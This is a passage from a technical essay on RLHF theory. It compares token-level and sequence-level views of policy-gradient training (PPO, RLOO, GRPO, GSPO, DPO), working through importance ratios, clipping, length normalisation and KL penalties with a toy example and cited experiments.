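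The soft value after b is the logarithm of an average exponential, the same kind of formula that made the agent too optimistic in the gamble. Here it is correct because the policy chooses the second token. The policy can actually raise the probability of the second b from 0.1 to 0.64, and it incurs the KL penalty for doing so. After an opening b, the average reward is 1.77 and the remaining penalty is 0.86, which leaves 0.92, the soft value in the table.

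### A bijection between two kinds of model

We could also have found the token probabilities without soft values, using only the chain rule of probability, which makes a response's probability the product of its token probabilities. In the first table, responses that begin with b have a total probability of 0.225 + 0.40 = 0.625, so this is the probability that the first token is b. If the first token is b, the second is also b with probability 0.40/0.625 = 0.64.

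Blondel, Sander and colleagues (2025) build a general result on this in *Autoregressive Language Models are Secretly Energy-Based Models*. An autoregressive model, such as an ordinary language model, assigns a probability to each possible next token. An energy-based model assigns each whole response a score and a probability proportional to the exponential of that score. When β = 1, the optimal policy for the KL-regularised objective is an energy-based model with the score r(x, y) + log π_ref(y|x).

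The result is a bijection, a one-to-one correspondence in which every model of either kind has exactly one partner of the other kind. Let r(s, u) be the token's contribution to the response score, and let q(s, u) be its logit, the raw number that a language model turns into a probability. Blondel and colleagues convert the first into the second by

q(s, u) = r(s, u) + log Σᵥ exp( q(su, v) )

for every token except the end token, whose logit is just its own contribution. The sum covers every token v that could come next, so the second term is the soft value of the longer prefix. This is the soft Bellman equation, the rule that ties the soft Q of a token to the soft values one step later, in the special case of deterministic transitions. It normally comes from solving an optimisation problem. Blondel and colleagues instead obtain it by summing out the last token of an energy-based model, dividing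 to get a conditional probability, and repeating the procedure one token earlier.

The link predates the work of Blondel and colleagues, which adds the explicit two-way conversion and an analysis of approximate conversions. *From Credit Assignment to Entropy Regularization* (2018) started from a target distribution over whole output sequences and derived the same kind of equations for a process whose transitions append a token to a string. Mai and colleagues also noted that, under deterministic dynamics, the 2008 and 2010 maximum entropy models are identical and both are energy-based models over trajectories.

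Converting logits to scores is much easier than converting scores to logits. The first takes a number of operations proportional to the vocabulary size times the response length, because each r(s, u) is a logit minus a soft value that we can compute directly. The second requires a sum over all possible continuations, whose number grows exponentially with length. Developers can write down the optimal distribution in one line, but they have no practical way to compute its next-token probabilities, so they still need to train a policy. Blondel and colleagues describe RLHF as distillation, in which an autoregressive model learns to imitate an energy-based one.

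### How much does an approximate match guarantee?

A trained network's logits will differ from the ideal ones. If no logit at any prefix is off by more than ε, and responses have at most T tokens, Blondel and colleagues prove that the KL divergence between the trained and ideal response distributions is at most 2Tε. An error of ε in the logits can change a token's average logit by at most ε and the logarithm of the normalising constant by at most ε, so each token contributes at most 2ε. The chain rule for KL divergence lets us add these contributions over the whole response.

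This bound is loose for long responses. With 1,000 tokens and ε = 0.01, it allows a divergence of 20, enough for two very different distributions. Hoeffding's lemma, a standard inequality for bounded random quantities, gives a bound of Tε²/2, or 0.05 in the same case. Small errors are therefore less harmful than the published bound suggests. Both bounds still depend on the worst error at any prefix, including prefixes that the model almost never reaches, and training does not directly control this error.

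Blondel and colleagues also show that some causal Transformer, a network that reads only earlier tokens, can bring ε as close to zero as we like. Their proof requires an embedding dimension, the length of the network's internal vector for each token, that grows with the vocabulary. The proof does not show whether training would find such a network.

The experiments used Transformers small enough for exact calculation. One setting had eight tokens and sequences of length four, giving 4,096 possible sequences, and the other had four tokens and sequences of length eight, giving 65,536. The networks had 3,633 or 76,609 parameters. For each setting, the team trained an autoregressive model and an energy-based model to fit a known distribution, and computed the loss by summing over every possible sequence. The energy-based network could attend to the whole sequence, while the autoregressive one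 could attend only to earlier tokens.

Both models reached the same minimum loss, and their loss curves stayed close throughout training. After conversion, the energy-based model's scores also matched the autoregressive model's logits, except when the target distribution put nearly all its probability on one sequence. In that case, the distributions converged but the logits did not. This is expected because once a token's probability is close to 1, large changes in its logit hardly affect that probability.

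These results confirm the mathematics in a setting without sampling error. They are weaker evidence about RLHF, because the models learned from a known distribution of sequences and had no reward to maximise, and real response spaces are far too large to enumerate.

### Lookahead in theory and in training

The bijection bears on whether a model that predicts one token at a time can plan. In the toy case, the optimal policy raises the probability of an opening b from 0.5 to 0.625. The first token earns no reward, so the whole increase comes from the reward that later tokens may earn. An autoregressive model with the right logits therefore accounts for future reward, even though it conditions only on past tokens.

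Blondel and colleagues use this to answer a criticism of teacher forcing, the usual way of training on written text, in which the model predicts each token given the true earlier ones. Bachmann and Nagarajan argued in 2024 that this objective is short-sighted and leads to planning failures. Blondel and colleagues reply that a model at the objective's exact minimum already looks ahead, so any failure must come from not reaching that minimum. In the lay summary of *Autoregressive Language Models are Secretly Energy-Based Models* for ICML 2026, a machine learning conference, they write that a model that predicts the next word perfectly acts as if it had planned its whole response.

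The word "perfectly" depends on the theorem holding in function space, where we may assign any number to any pair of prefix and token, as if filling in a table. A real network must produce those numbers from shared parameters. Blondel and colleagues acknowledge that its logits must both capture the immediate score and summarise every possible future. An energy-based network can read the complete response before scoring it, so its task may be much easier to learn. They leave open how the two compare in difficulty.

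Other researchers have tried to make lookahead easier. In *Thinking into the Future*, Noci, Bachmann and colleagues object that next-token prediction forces a model to commit to one choice at every step and gives every token the same amount of computation. The bijection partly resolves the first problem, since committing to one token at a time loses nothing if the probabilities are right. It doesn't resolve the second, because getting a probability right may take more computation than one pass through the network allows.

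*Energy-Based Fine-Tuning* (Jelassi, Kwun and colleagues, 2026) focuses on errors that build up as a model generates text. Under teacher forcing, the model never practises continuing from its own mistakes. The paper's method trains the model on its own generated sequences, so that certain statistics of these match those of real completions. In its experiments, the method equalled reinforcement learning with checkable rewards on accuracy, without using a reward. This is compatible with the theorem because two training methods with the same ideal solution can leave a real model with different errors, even though a model at the exact minimum would have no errors to accumulate.

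### What the coincidence requires

The proof takes the prompt as given. During training, prompts are drawn at random from a data set, and the model doesn't control the draw. Suppose we applied the trajectory-level formula to prompts and responses together, with p(x) as the frequency of prompt x. Summing over the responses would give each prompt a weight of p(x) · Z(x), which would overstate how often easy prompts, those with a high Z, occur. Levine's equation for the random case shows this effect, since conditioning on success changes the distribution of starting states as well as the transitions.

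For example, suppose half the prompts are the toy prompt, with Z = 2, and half are a harder one on which every response earns −ln 2, so that Z = 0.5. The joint model gives the toy prompt a probability of 0.8 and the whole task a soft value of ln 1.25, or 0.22, although the true average is 0. The best response policy for each prompt stays the same, but a training procedure that fitted the joint distribution would give the toy prompt four times as much weight as the harder one.

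With a learned reward, calling a prompt "easy" may be meaningless, because comparisons don't determine the reward's overall level for a prompt. Raising that level raises Z, so the joint model could favour a prompt only because of an arbitrary constant in the reward model. Levine's remedy is to hold both the starting distribution and the dynamics at their true values. The KL-regularised objective holds the starting distribution fixed when it averages over prompts at their actual frequency. Each prompt then has its own normalising constant, as in the definition of sequence models in *Distributional Reinforcement Learning for Energy-Based Sequential Models* (2019), and the arbitrary constants cancel.

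Discounting also breaks the proof. With a discount factor γ below 1, a token adds γV(su) to the exponent but the next token subtracts the full V(su), so the terms no longer cancel. Gleave and Toyer restore the cancellation by raising the probability of each later action to a power of γ, but the resulting density is not normalised. In the toy case with γ = 0.5, applying these powers to the ratios between optimal and reference probabilities gives values for the four responses that sum to 0.89 rather than 1.

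In Levine's interpretation, a discount factor γ is equivalent to a probability of 1 − γ that the episode ends after each step, whatever the agent does. This explains the failure, because the transitions are then random and the two backups differ again. *ShiQ* (2025), which applies Bellman equations to language models, sets γ = 1 when only a reward for the whole response is available.

Responses must also end. The backward calculation starts from the last token, and if a model sometimes wrote forever, the probabilities of its finished responses would add up to less than 1. Blondel and colleagues make the end token certain once a response reaches its maximum length. With a reference model that always finishes eventually and rewards no greater than R, Z is at most exp(R/β). Without a reference model, Z can be infinite because the number of possible responses grows so quickly with length.

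Finally, the policy must be able to represent the optimum. Suppose that training on the toy case could change only the first token, and that the second always followed the reference model. Opening with a would then give an average reward of 0.35, and opening with b only 0.28. The best restricted policy picks b with probability 0.48, slightly below the reference model's 0.5, whereas the unrestricted optimum picks it with probability 0.625. For the restricted policy, the second token is a chance event, so the soft value of ln 2.5 after b includes reward that the policy cannot obtain. Training normally updates all the token probabilities, but through shared parameters, so a network may be unable to make the second b more likely here without also changing what it writes elsewhere.

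## When do the two views of RLHF agree, and which training choices break the agreement?

The two views share an optimal policy, but training moves toward it in small steps. At each step, developers sample responses, score them and estimate a gradient, the direction in which a small change to the network's parameters raises the objective fastest. They then adjust the parameters slightly in that direction. Both views give the same gradient, provided that the samples come from the current policy and the reward is not discounted. Practical algorithms often relax one of these conditions or add corrections that treat tokens and responses differently.

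### One objective, one gradient

Averaging each token's log ratio over the policy's choices at its prefix, and then over prefixes, gives the chain rule for KL divergence:

KL( π(·|x) ‖ π_ref(·|x) ) = E[ Σₜ KL( π(·|sₜ) ‖ π_ref(·|sₜ) ) ]

The average on the right is over prefixes that the policy reaches. In the toy case, the optimal policy's divergence is 0.032 at the first token, 0.057 after the opening token a and 0.858 after the opening token b. The policy opens with b 62.5% of the time, so the total is 0.589, the same as the divergence computed from the four response probabilities. Weighting the prefixes by how often the reference model reaches them would give 0.489 instead, so a developer who measures the penalty on responses that the policy didn't generate is measuring the wrong quantity.

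If a response's whole reward R is given at its last token and rewards are not discounted, the reward still to come from every prefix of that response is R, the same reward the response receives in the bandit view.

For the gradient, REINFORCE multiplies the reward of a sampled response by the gradient of its log probability. That log probability is a sum over tokens, so

∇J = E[ R · ∇log π(y|x) ] = E[ Σₜ R · ∇log π(yₜ|sₜ) ]

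The left-hand expression belongs to the sequence-level view and the right-hand one to the token-level view. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives this form for language models and adds that it doesn't identify which tokens earned the reward. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, derive the token form and show that we may subtract a baseline from R, even a different one at each prefix. The next-token probabilities sum to 1, so the average of ∇log π(u|s) over the policy's own choices is zero. A baseline that doesn't depend on the chosen token therefore affects the noise of the estimate without changing its average.

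The two expressions for the gradient agree even when the gradient points away from the optimum. In the toy case, θ is the logit of b minus the logit of a for the first token. At the start of training, when the policy equals the reference model, both expressions give a slope of −0.017 with respect to θ. The first step therefore makes an opening b less likely, although the optimum makes it more likely. The slope changes sign only after training has made the second b more likely.

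### A discount below 1

A discount factor γ below 1 affects the token-level view but not the bandit view, which has only one step. The token at position t of a T-token response receives credit for γ^(T−t) · R, where R is the reward at the end of the response. At γ = 0.99, the first token of a 1,000-token response gets about 0.004% of the reward, and at γ = 0.999 it gets 37%.

Discounting also makes a response's value depend on its length. Of two correct answers with the same positive reward, the shorter is worth more, and if the reward is negative, the policy gains by postponing it. In the toy case, discounting changes the optimal policy even though all responses have the same length. With γ = 0.5, the policy starts with b with probability 0.56 instead of 0.625 and writes bb with probability 0.36 instead of 0.40, because the value of what follows is halved when the policy chooses the first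 token. According to *Back to Basics*, PPO for RLHF uses a discount factor of 1, which avoids the problem.

### Advantages from an imperfect value function

PPO uses the freedom to choose a baseline at each prefix. It trains a second network to estimate V̂(s), the average reward the current policy earns from prefix s, and then combines these estimates with the actual reward by a method called generalised advantage estimation. The method measures how much the estimate changes at each token, δₜ = rₜ + V̂(sₜ₊₁) − V̂(sₜ), and adds up the changes from token t onward with weights 1, λ, λ² and so on. When all the reward is on the last token and γ = 1, the sum becomes

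Âₜ = λ^(T−t) · R − V̂(sₜ) + (1 − λ) · [ V̂(sₜ₊₁) + λ V̂(sₜ₊₂) + … ]

When λ = 1, the bracketed term drops out and V̂ is only a baseline, so even large errors in V̂ don't bias the gradient and the two views still agree on average. When λ is below 1, the value network's estimates replace part of the actual reward. At λ = 0.95, a token 100 places before the end receives 0.6% of the actual reward, and nearly all of its credit comes from V̂. An exact V̂ reduces noise without adding bias, but an inaccurate one changes the gradient's direction, an error that the sequence-level view does not have.

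*Back to Basics* tested this trade-off on a 7-billion-parameter Llama model trained on dialogue preferences, with λ set to 0, 0.5, 0.95 and 1. Reward fell steadily as λ fell, so the unbiased setting, λ = 1, performed best. The proposed explanation is that a fine-tuned language model already concentrates its probability on a few tokens at each step, which keeps the noise low enough that reducing it further doesn't justify the added bias. However, the responses averaged only 17 to 104 tokens, depending on the algorithm, while reasoning models write thousands.

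Two popular algorithms use no value network. REINFORCE leave-one-out (RLOO) samples several responses to the same prompt and uses the average reward of the others as the baseline for each. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which DeepSeek used to train its R1 reasoning model, subtracts the whole group's average reward from each response's reward and divides the result by the group's standard deviation. Liu and colleagues point out that, before dividing, GRPO's difference is (G − 1)/G times RLOO's for a group of G responses. Both algorithms give every token in a response the same advantage, so on fresh samples neither uses the split into tokens.

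### Samples from an older policy

Generating text is slow, so developers usually sample a large batch of responses, split it into smaller batches and update the policy on each. After the first update, the remaining responses come from an older policy, π_old. Importance sampling corrects for this by weighting each sample by the ratio of its probability under the new policy to its probability under π_old. The sample is the whole response in the sequence-level view, but may be a single token in the token-level view.

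The ratio wₜ is the new probability of token t divided by its old probability. Suppose the reference model produced the response bb in the toy case and the policy has since reached the optimum.

| Weight | Formula at token t | Weight on first b | Weight on second b |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token ratio (PPO and GRPO) | wₜ | 1.25 | 6.4 |
| Full-sequence ratio | w₁ · w₂ · … · w_T | 8 | 8 |
| Prefix ratio | w₁ · w₂ · … · wₜ | 1.25 | 8 |
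| Length-normalised ratio (GSPO) | (w₁ · w₂ · … · w_T)^(1/T) | 2.83 | 2.83 |

On fresh samples, every importance ratio would be 1. On old samples, only the full-sequence ratio gives the exact gradient when the reward is for the whole response. This ratio is noisy because it multiplies one factor per token. If 1,000 tokens each became 1% more likely, the product would be about 21,000. *Baselines and Score Centering in Policy Gradient Estimation* (2026) notes that on long agent transcripts these ratios can span several orders of magnitude, so that a few samples dominate the average.

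The token ratio behaves better numerically, but it corrects only for what the new policy would do at each stored prefix, not for whether that policy would have reached the prefix. *FlashREINFORCE* (2026) shows that the gap between the true objective and the one optimised with token ratios is at most A_max · T² · κ, where A_max is the largest advantage in absolute value, T is the fixed length, and κ is the average over positions of the largest KL divergence between the two policies. For an advantage of at most 1 and a divergence of one in a million per token, the bound is 0.01 at 100 tokens. At 1,000 tokens it is 1, which is too loose to be useful for rewards between 0 and 1. This is a worst case, but the bound's growth with the square of the length explains why an approximation that was harmless for chat replies might fail on long reasoning.

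In *Stabilizing Reinforcement Learning with LLMs*, Zheng, Lin and colleagues (2025) reach the same conclusion starting from the sequence-level objective. They write each token ratio as 1 + δₜ, with δₜ small. The product of the ratios is then approximately 1 + Σₜ δₜ, and differentiating that sum gives exactly the token-level gradient. The token-level objective is therefore a first-order approximation to the sequence-level one that drops products such as δ₁δ₂. They add that even samples generated with the current parameters are slightly off-policy, because the generation and training software compute slightly different probabilities from the same parameters.

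### The prefix ratio and its hidden assumption

Zhang, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Importance Sampling in LLM Policy Optimization*, propose using the prefix ratio. It corrects for how the old and current policies differ in their probability of reaching the prefix and choosing the token. It omits the ratios of later tokens, which average 1 under the old policy and add noise. They prove that it has a lower variance than the full-sequence ratio. If the ratios at different positions are independent and each has a variance of 0.001, the full-sequence ratio at position 1,000 of an 8,000-token response has about 1,700 times the variance of the prefix ratio.

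The proof that the prefix-ratio gradient is unbiased requires an advantage that depends only on the prefix and the current token. CTPO instead uses GRPO's advantage, which depends on the reward of the complete response. The old policy generated the rest of that response, so each token's credit depends on how the old policy continues. In the toy case, this can reverse the sign of the first token's update. When the reference model generates the responses, those that open with b earn an average reward of 0.28 and those that open with a earn 0.35, so the prefix ratio pushes the first token towards a. Under the new policy, the averages are 1.77 for b and 0.46 for a, so the correct push is towards b, which the full-sequence ratio gives. CTPO therefore replaces one bias with a smaller one.

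Zhang and colleagues trained two Qwen3 models on about 40,000 mathematics problems. The models could run Python code up to five times per problem, with a limit of 8,000 tokens. The researchers kept the other settings the same and measured average accuracy on four sets of competition problems, with 32 attempts per problem.

| Algorithm | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-14B |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO (token ratio) | 43.2 | 54.6 |
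| GSPO (length-normalised ratio) | 47.7 | 55.5 |
| CTPO with fixed clipping | not reported | 55.7 |
| CTPO (prefix ratio, clipping range widens with position) | 51.4 | 58.8 |

The third row matters most for the dispute over ratios. On the larger model, the prefix ratio with ordinary fixed clipping beats GSPO by 0.2 points, so almost all of the advantage over GSPO comes from the clipping schedule. Most of the schedule's gain comes from AIME 2025, where accuracy rose from 55.5 to 65.0, while accuracy on the other three contests changed by 1.6 points or less. Plain GRPO did best on the HMMT problems with the larger model, scoring 51.5 against CTPO's 48.0.

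### Clipping tokens or clipping responses

PPO introduced clipping to stop a policy from moving too far on old data. For each token, it maximises the smaller of wₜÂₜ and the same product with wₜ clipped to between 1 − ε and 1 + ε. Once a token with a positive advantage has become more than 1 + ε times as likely, its gradient is zero. Clipping limits changes only in the direction the advantage favours, so a token with a negative advantage can still have a very large weight if it becomes much more likely.

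Clipping does little when training is nearly on-policy. *Back to Basics* found that it affected less than 5% of the loss in its RLHF runs, and that removing it either left the reward unchanged or slightly improved it. Clipping has more effect in long reasoning runs with several updates per batch, where it matters whether clipping is applied per token or per response.

Zheng, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Group Sequence Policy Optimization*, blame token ratios for training runs in which a model collapses and can't be recovered, even from an earlier checkpoint. They argue that each token ratio rests on one draw from its next-token distribution and so can't correct that distribution. They also hold that "the unit of optimization objective should match the unit of reward", so their method, GSPO, gives each response a single ratio, the geometric mean of its token ratios, and clips the whole response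 or none of it.

That last argument would also rule out sequence ratios, since each one rests on a single draw of the response it weights. Importance sampling works in both cases by averaging over many samples. The token ratio's real defect is that it lacks a prefix correction, which GSPO doesn't supply either. In the toy case, GSPO's ratio for bb is 2.83, but an exact correction needs 8. Zhang and colleagues make the same objection.

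The experiments support GSPO better than the argument does. "Group Sequence Policy Optimization" compares GSPO with a carefully tuned GRPO run, training a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model with four updates per batch. With the same computation, GSPO reached higher training rewards and better scores on mathematics and programming benchmarks, even though it clipped about a hundred times as many tokens. The clipping ranges differ as much as the ratios do. GSPO's range runs from 0.0003 below 1 to 0.0004 above it, and GRPO's from 0.2 below to 0.27 above.

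A response with a positive advantage leaves GSPO's clipping range once its average token is 0.04% likelier. At that point, a 1,000-token response as a whole is 1.5 times as likely as before, and an 8,000-token response is 25 times as likely. GSPO's ratio is a good measure of drift per token, but it has almost no effect as a weight, because a response with a positive advantage that isn't clipped has a weight of at most 1.0004. *Group-Relative REINFORCE Is Secretly an Off-Policy Algorithm* (2025) tested this by training another 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model with GSPO's clipping, once with the sequence weights and once without. The reward curves mostly overlapped. This is a single preliminary experiment, but the arithmetic gives us reason to expect the same result elsewhere.

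So GSPO probably helps because it discards whole responses that have drifted and doesn't multiply gradients by noisy token ratios. *Is the Importance Ratio Necessary for Stable Reinforcement Learning in LLMs?* (2026) analyses the second effect and finds that setting the weight to 1 removes the noise from large ratios but adds a bias, which grows with the distance between the two policies and vanishes on fresh samples. But *Orchestrating Tokens and Sequences* (2026) argues that a single ratio per response obscures differences between tokens, and that GSPO often needs clipping ranges so tight that they slow learning.

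Part of the GSPO result also depends on the type of network. The Qwen3 model is a mixture of experts, which sends each token through a few of its many sub-networks. After a single update, about 10% of the sub-networks chosen for the same response changed, which makes individual token probabilities change sharply. GRPO trained normally only when the team stored the old choices and reused them (Routing Replay), while GSPO didn't need this. Dense networks don't have this source of instability because they don't choose between sub-networks.

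*Stabilizing Reinforcement Learning with LLMs*, a later paper by the same lead author, derives the token-level objective as a valid approximation for small policy changes. The earlier paper had called this objective ill-posed, but the mathematics supports the later position. After experiments that used hundreds of thousands of GPU hours, Zheng and colleagues concluded that a plain policy gradient with token-level correction was the most stable method on fresh samples. With several updates per batch, clipping and Routing Replay both became necessary.

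### Dividing by the length of the response

GRPO averages over the tokens of a response, although the chain rule calls for a sum. Each token therefore has weight A/T, where A is the advantage and T is the response length. Liu and colleagues point out that short correct responses then get a larger push per token, and long incorrect ones get a smaller penalty per token. With an advantage of −1, each token receives −0.01 in a wrong answer of 100 tokens but −0.001 in one of 1,000 tokens, so training favors longer wrong answers over shorter ones.

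Dividing by length T changes what the policy is rewarded for, but it does not make the token and sequence views disagree, because one could make the same change in either. On fresh samples, with the baseline b held fixed for the step, the division gives the gradient of the average of (R − b)/T. A bandit with (R − b)/T as its reward would have the same gradient.

GSPO also divides by the sequence length T, despite its emphasis on sequences. The exponent 1/T in its ratio becomes a factor of 1/T in the gradient, as the GSPO paper's gradient formula shows. Liu and colleagues also found this division in all five open-source PPO implementations they examined, although PPO's formula doesn't include it. They suspect that programmers carried it over from pretraining, where it is harmless because every sequence has the same length.

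The fix, called Dr. GRPO, drops the division by length and by the group's standard deviation. In tests on a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model trained on school mathematics problems, responses under GRPO kept getting longer even after the reward had levelled off. Under Dr. GRPO they stopped growing, and incorrect responses on the test problems became much shorter, with similar accuracy. GRPO's loss had therefore caused some of the growth in length that people had attributed to the model learning to think.

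Dividing by the standard deviation of a prompt's rewards scales every token of every response to that prompt by the same factor, so it can't make the two views disagree. It does change how much each prompt counts. With rewards of 0 and 1, a prompt that the policy gets right seven times in eight counts 1.5 times as much as one it gets right half the time.

Unequal weights within a group also bias the updates to shared prefixes, an effect Fontana, Simoni and colleagues identify in *On the Hidden Objective Biases of Group-based Reinforcement Learning*. Suppose a correct response of 100 tokens and an incorrect one of 1,000 tokens open with the same word, and their advantages are +1 and −1. With equal weights, the advantages cancel on that word, as they should, since the word made no difference to the outcome. After division by length, the word receives a net push of 0.01 − 0.001 = 0.009 towards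 higher probability, only because the correct response was shorter.

### The KL penalty in the reward or in the loss

PPO and RLOO subtract the KL penalty from the reward before computing advantages. GRPO instead adds a penalty for each token to the loss and differentiates it directly, a difference from RLOO that Lambert also notes. The two penalties have the same average value by the chain rule for KL divergence, but their gradients differ.

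When the penalty for departing from the reference model is part of the reward, the gradient for a token includes every later penalty that the token leads to. When the penalty is in the loss, the usual implementation treats the sampled prefixes as fixed, so the gradient for a token includes only the penalty at that token. The chain rule requires an average over prefixes that the policy reaches, and the gradient of the loss version leaves out the effect of the policy's earlier choices on which prefixes those are.

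In the toy case, the second token's probabilities are the same in both versions because no tokens follow it. For the first token, the later penalty is 0.858 after an opening b and 0.057 after an opening a. The loss version omits this penalty and compares only the average rewards, 1.77 for b and 0.46 for a. Training therefore settles on an opening b with probability 0.79 instead of 0.625. The resulting policy earns more reward than the optimal policy but incurs a larger total penalty, so its net score is 0.63, below the optimum of 0.69.

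GRPO's usual estimate of the KL penalty changes the gradient again. For each sampled token, it computes q − log q − 1, where q is the token's probability under the reference model divided by its probability under the policy. Averaged over fresh samples from the policy, this equals KL(π ‖ π_ref). But differentiating it with the samples held fixed gives, on average, the gradient of KL(π_ref ‖ π), which mostly penalizes the policy for assigning low probability to tokens that are likely under the reference model. Many reasoning runs avoid these issues because they set the penalty coefficient β to zero.

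### Four algorithms side by side

| | PPO | RLOO | GRPO | GSPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | Learned value of each prefix | Average reward of the other responses | Group average, then division by standard deviation | Same as GRPO |
| Correction for old samples | Token ratio | None | Token ratio | Geometric mean of token ratios |
| Unit of clipping | Token | None | Token | Response |
| Division by length | Not in the formula, but common in code | No | Yes | Yes, through the exponent |
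| KL penalty | In the reward | In the reward | In the loss | Omitted from the paper's formulas |

RLOO is closest to the case where the two views agree. The other methods differ from that case in different ways, so comparing any two of them tests several training choices at once. A method can also combine sequence-level and token-level choices. For example, the GSPO paper includes a variant, GSPO-token, that keeps the sequence-level ratio and clipping but allows a separate advantage for each token. When every token in a response has the same advantage, GSPO-token has the same gradient as GSPO.

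*Back to Basics* is closer to a clean test because it compares REINFORCE on whole responses with a policy gradient that uses a learned baseline at each prefix. It measures how often GPT-4 prefers a model's output to an existing response.

| Algorithm | Summaries (Pythia) | Dialogue (Pythia) | Dialogue (Llama) |
|---|---|---|---|
| REINFORCE, whole response | 70.7 | 37.9 | 55.3 |
| Policy gradient, per-prefix baseline | 70.4 | 36.4 | 52.3 |
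| PPO | 67.6 | 29.2 | 32.0 |
| RLOO, four samples | 77.9 | 43.7 | 64.1 |

The first two rows differ by 0.3 to 3 points. On this evidence, a learned baseline for each prefix did not help with short responses, and leaving it out has the advantage of saving a whole network. PPO's much larger deficit can't come from treating tokens as actions, since the method in the second row does that too. In the dialogue runs, PPO's outputs averaged 17 tokens and RLOO's averaged 61, which suggests that this PPO run had a separate problem.

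### Is it reinforcement learning in name only?

Some researchers conclude from the agreement that the token-level view is unnecessary. REBEL, a 2024 algorithm that trains a policy by regression on differences in reward, treats any process with deterministic transitions as a bandit over whole trajectories. Samineni, Kalwar and colleagues (2025) go further in *RL in Name Only?*, arguing that two assumptions in the usual set-up together reduce the decision process to a contextual bandit and make GRPO equivalent to filtered supervised fine-tuning, in which a model repeatedly trains on its own correct answers. The assumptions are that a state consists only of the actions so far and that every token receives an equal share of a reward given at the end.

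The derivation starts from GRPO's objective, drops the KL penalty and assumes that all ratios lie within the clipping range. Every token in a response has the same advantage, so the advantage factors out of the sum over tokens. With rewards of 0 and 1, all correct responses to a prompt share one positive weight, and all incorrect responses share one negative weight. The resulting objective raises the log probability of correct responses and lowers that of incorrect ones. The derivation then replaces GRPO's weights, which vary with the difficulty of the prompt, with equal weights.

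The reduction to a bandit is correct for optimal policies, but it doesn't settle whether the problem is sequential. With deterministic transitions, a plan never has to react to chance, but partial plans can still contain useful information. For example, a maze with reliable doors also reduces to a bandit, with one arm for each list of turns. Trying complete lists at random would be a poor way to search it because that ignores the information in partial routes.

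Supervised fine-tuning on filtered, fresh samples can also be described as reinforcement learning. If the reward r is 0 or 1, training on only the correct responses has the average gradient E[r ∇log π], which is REINFORCE without a baseline. Training against only the incorrect responses gives E[−(1 − r) ∇log π], which is the same vector because ∇log π averages to zero. Doing both gives twice that vector. Before any division by length, all three methods are therefore policy gradients with different baselines.

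Samineni and colleagues tested all three against GRPO on grade-school word problems (GSM8K) and on Countdown, where the model must combine three or four numbers to reach a target.

| Method | GSM8K, 0.5B model | Countdown, 0.5B model | GSM8K, 1.5B model | Countdown, 1.5B model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 55.87 | 37.73 | 78.24 | 71.43 |
| Correct responses only | 51.71 | 44.01 | 74.98 | 53.57 |
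| Incorrect responses only | 55.27 | 0.00 | 76.04 | 0.00 |
| Both | 55.72 | 37.86 | 76.37 | 65.89 |

On GSM8K, the last row supports the claim of equivalence. So do results from two models of 7 and 8 billion parameters, where GRPO, PPO and fine-tuning on both kinds of response all scored within two points of one another. PPO's value function gave no benefit there. Elsewhere, "equivalent" is too strong. GRPO leads by 5.5 points on Countdown with the larger model. When a 3-billion-parameter Llama model was trained on GSM8K and tested on harder problems, fine-tuning on both kinds of response scored 49.4 and GRPO scored 34.0.

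The Countdown results are the best evidence against the paper's thesis. Three methods whose ideal average gradients point in the same direction scored 54, 0 and 66 on the larger model. Length division, filtering and sample reuse may explain some of the spread, but noise alone could produce much of it. When a model almost never succeeds, training against failures lowers the probability of thousands of unrelated wrong answers and relies on the average effect to favor the rare right ones.

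The toy case lets us put a number on such noise. Consider again the slope for the first token at the start of training, −0.017. If we estimate it from one response, using the reward minus its overall average, the standard deviation is 0.32, or 18 times the slope itself. We would need about 340 responses before the typical error was as small as the quantity we wanted. Now suppose we know the average reward after each opening, 0.35 for a and 0.28 for b, and use that in place of the sampled reward. Every sample then gives exactly −0.017. The objective and the average gradient are the same, and the token-level calculation has removed all the noise, which came from the second token. (The noise vanishes completely only because the two openings are equally likely.)

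Uniform credit is therefore a design choice in GRPO, not a consequence of deterministic transitions. It is also not wrong on average. When the only reward comes at the end and is undiscounted, the return from every state equals the full reward, contrary to Samineni and colleagues' claim that uniform credit ignores the return from intermediate states. Dividing by length is also a likelier cause of growing response lengths than uniform credit, which they name as the main cause. Dr. GRPO removes the division but keeps uniform credit, and the excess growth stops.

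The benefit of the token-level view depends on whether anyone can estimate the value of a prefix well enough, and there are practical reasons for doubt. In *Stabilizing Reinforcement Learning with LLMs*, Zheng and colleagues leave out value networks because they found it "inherently difficult (if not impossible)" to make them reliable at scale. In *SPPO*, Wang, Li and colleagues report that token-level PPO assigns credit unstably over long chains of reasoning, and they propose a sequence-level PPO that also avoids GRPO's need for several samples per prompt. A good estimate of prefix values would be worth hundreds of samples even in a two-token problem, but using a poor one with λ below 1 is worse than using none.

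## What does DPO learn about individual tokens?

DPO fits the policy directly to comparisons of whole responses, without the separate network that PPO trains to estimate the value of each prefix. Developers have found that network hard to make reliable. Rafailov and colleagues argued in 2024 that a model trained with DPO still contains an estimate of how much each token helps or hurts, which we can read from its probabilities. They reached this conclusion by deriving DPO again in the token-level view.

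### Two derivations of one loss

The original, sequence-level derivation starts from the formula for the optimal policy, in which a response's probability is its reference probability times exp(r(x, y)/β), divided by Z(x). Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

r(x, y) = β log( π_opt(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ) + β log Z(x)

Nobody can compute Z(x) for a real model, but two responses to the same prompt share it, so it cancels from the reward difference in the Bradley–Terry model:

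P(y preferred to y′) = σ( β log( π_opt(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ) − β log( π_opt(y′|x) / π_ref(y′|x) ) )

DPO replaces π_opt with the policy being trained, π, and minimises the negative logarithm of this probability over the collected comparisons. *Value-Incentivized Preference Optimization* (Cen, Mei and colleagues, 2024) gives the algebra with β in the right places, unlike the summary by Rafailov and colleagues. In the toy case, with β = 1, the log ratio of bb is ln(0.40/0.05) = ln 8 and that of ab is ln(0.25/0.25) = 0. The formula therefore predicts that a judge picks bb over ab with probability 8/9, the same probability the rewards gave.

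The token-level derivation starts from the optimal probability of a single token, π_ref(u|s) · exp(A(s, u)/β). Writing out the soft advantage and solving for the token's reward gives

r(s, u) = β log( π_opt(u|s) / π_ref(u|s) ) + V(s) − V(su)

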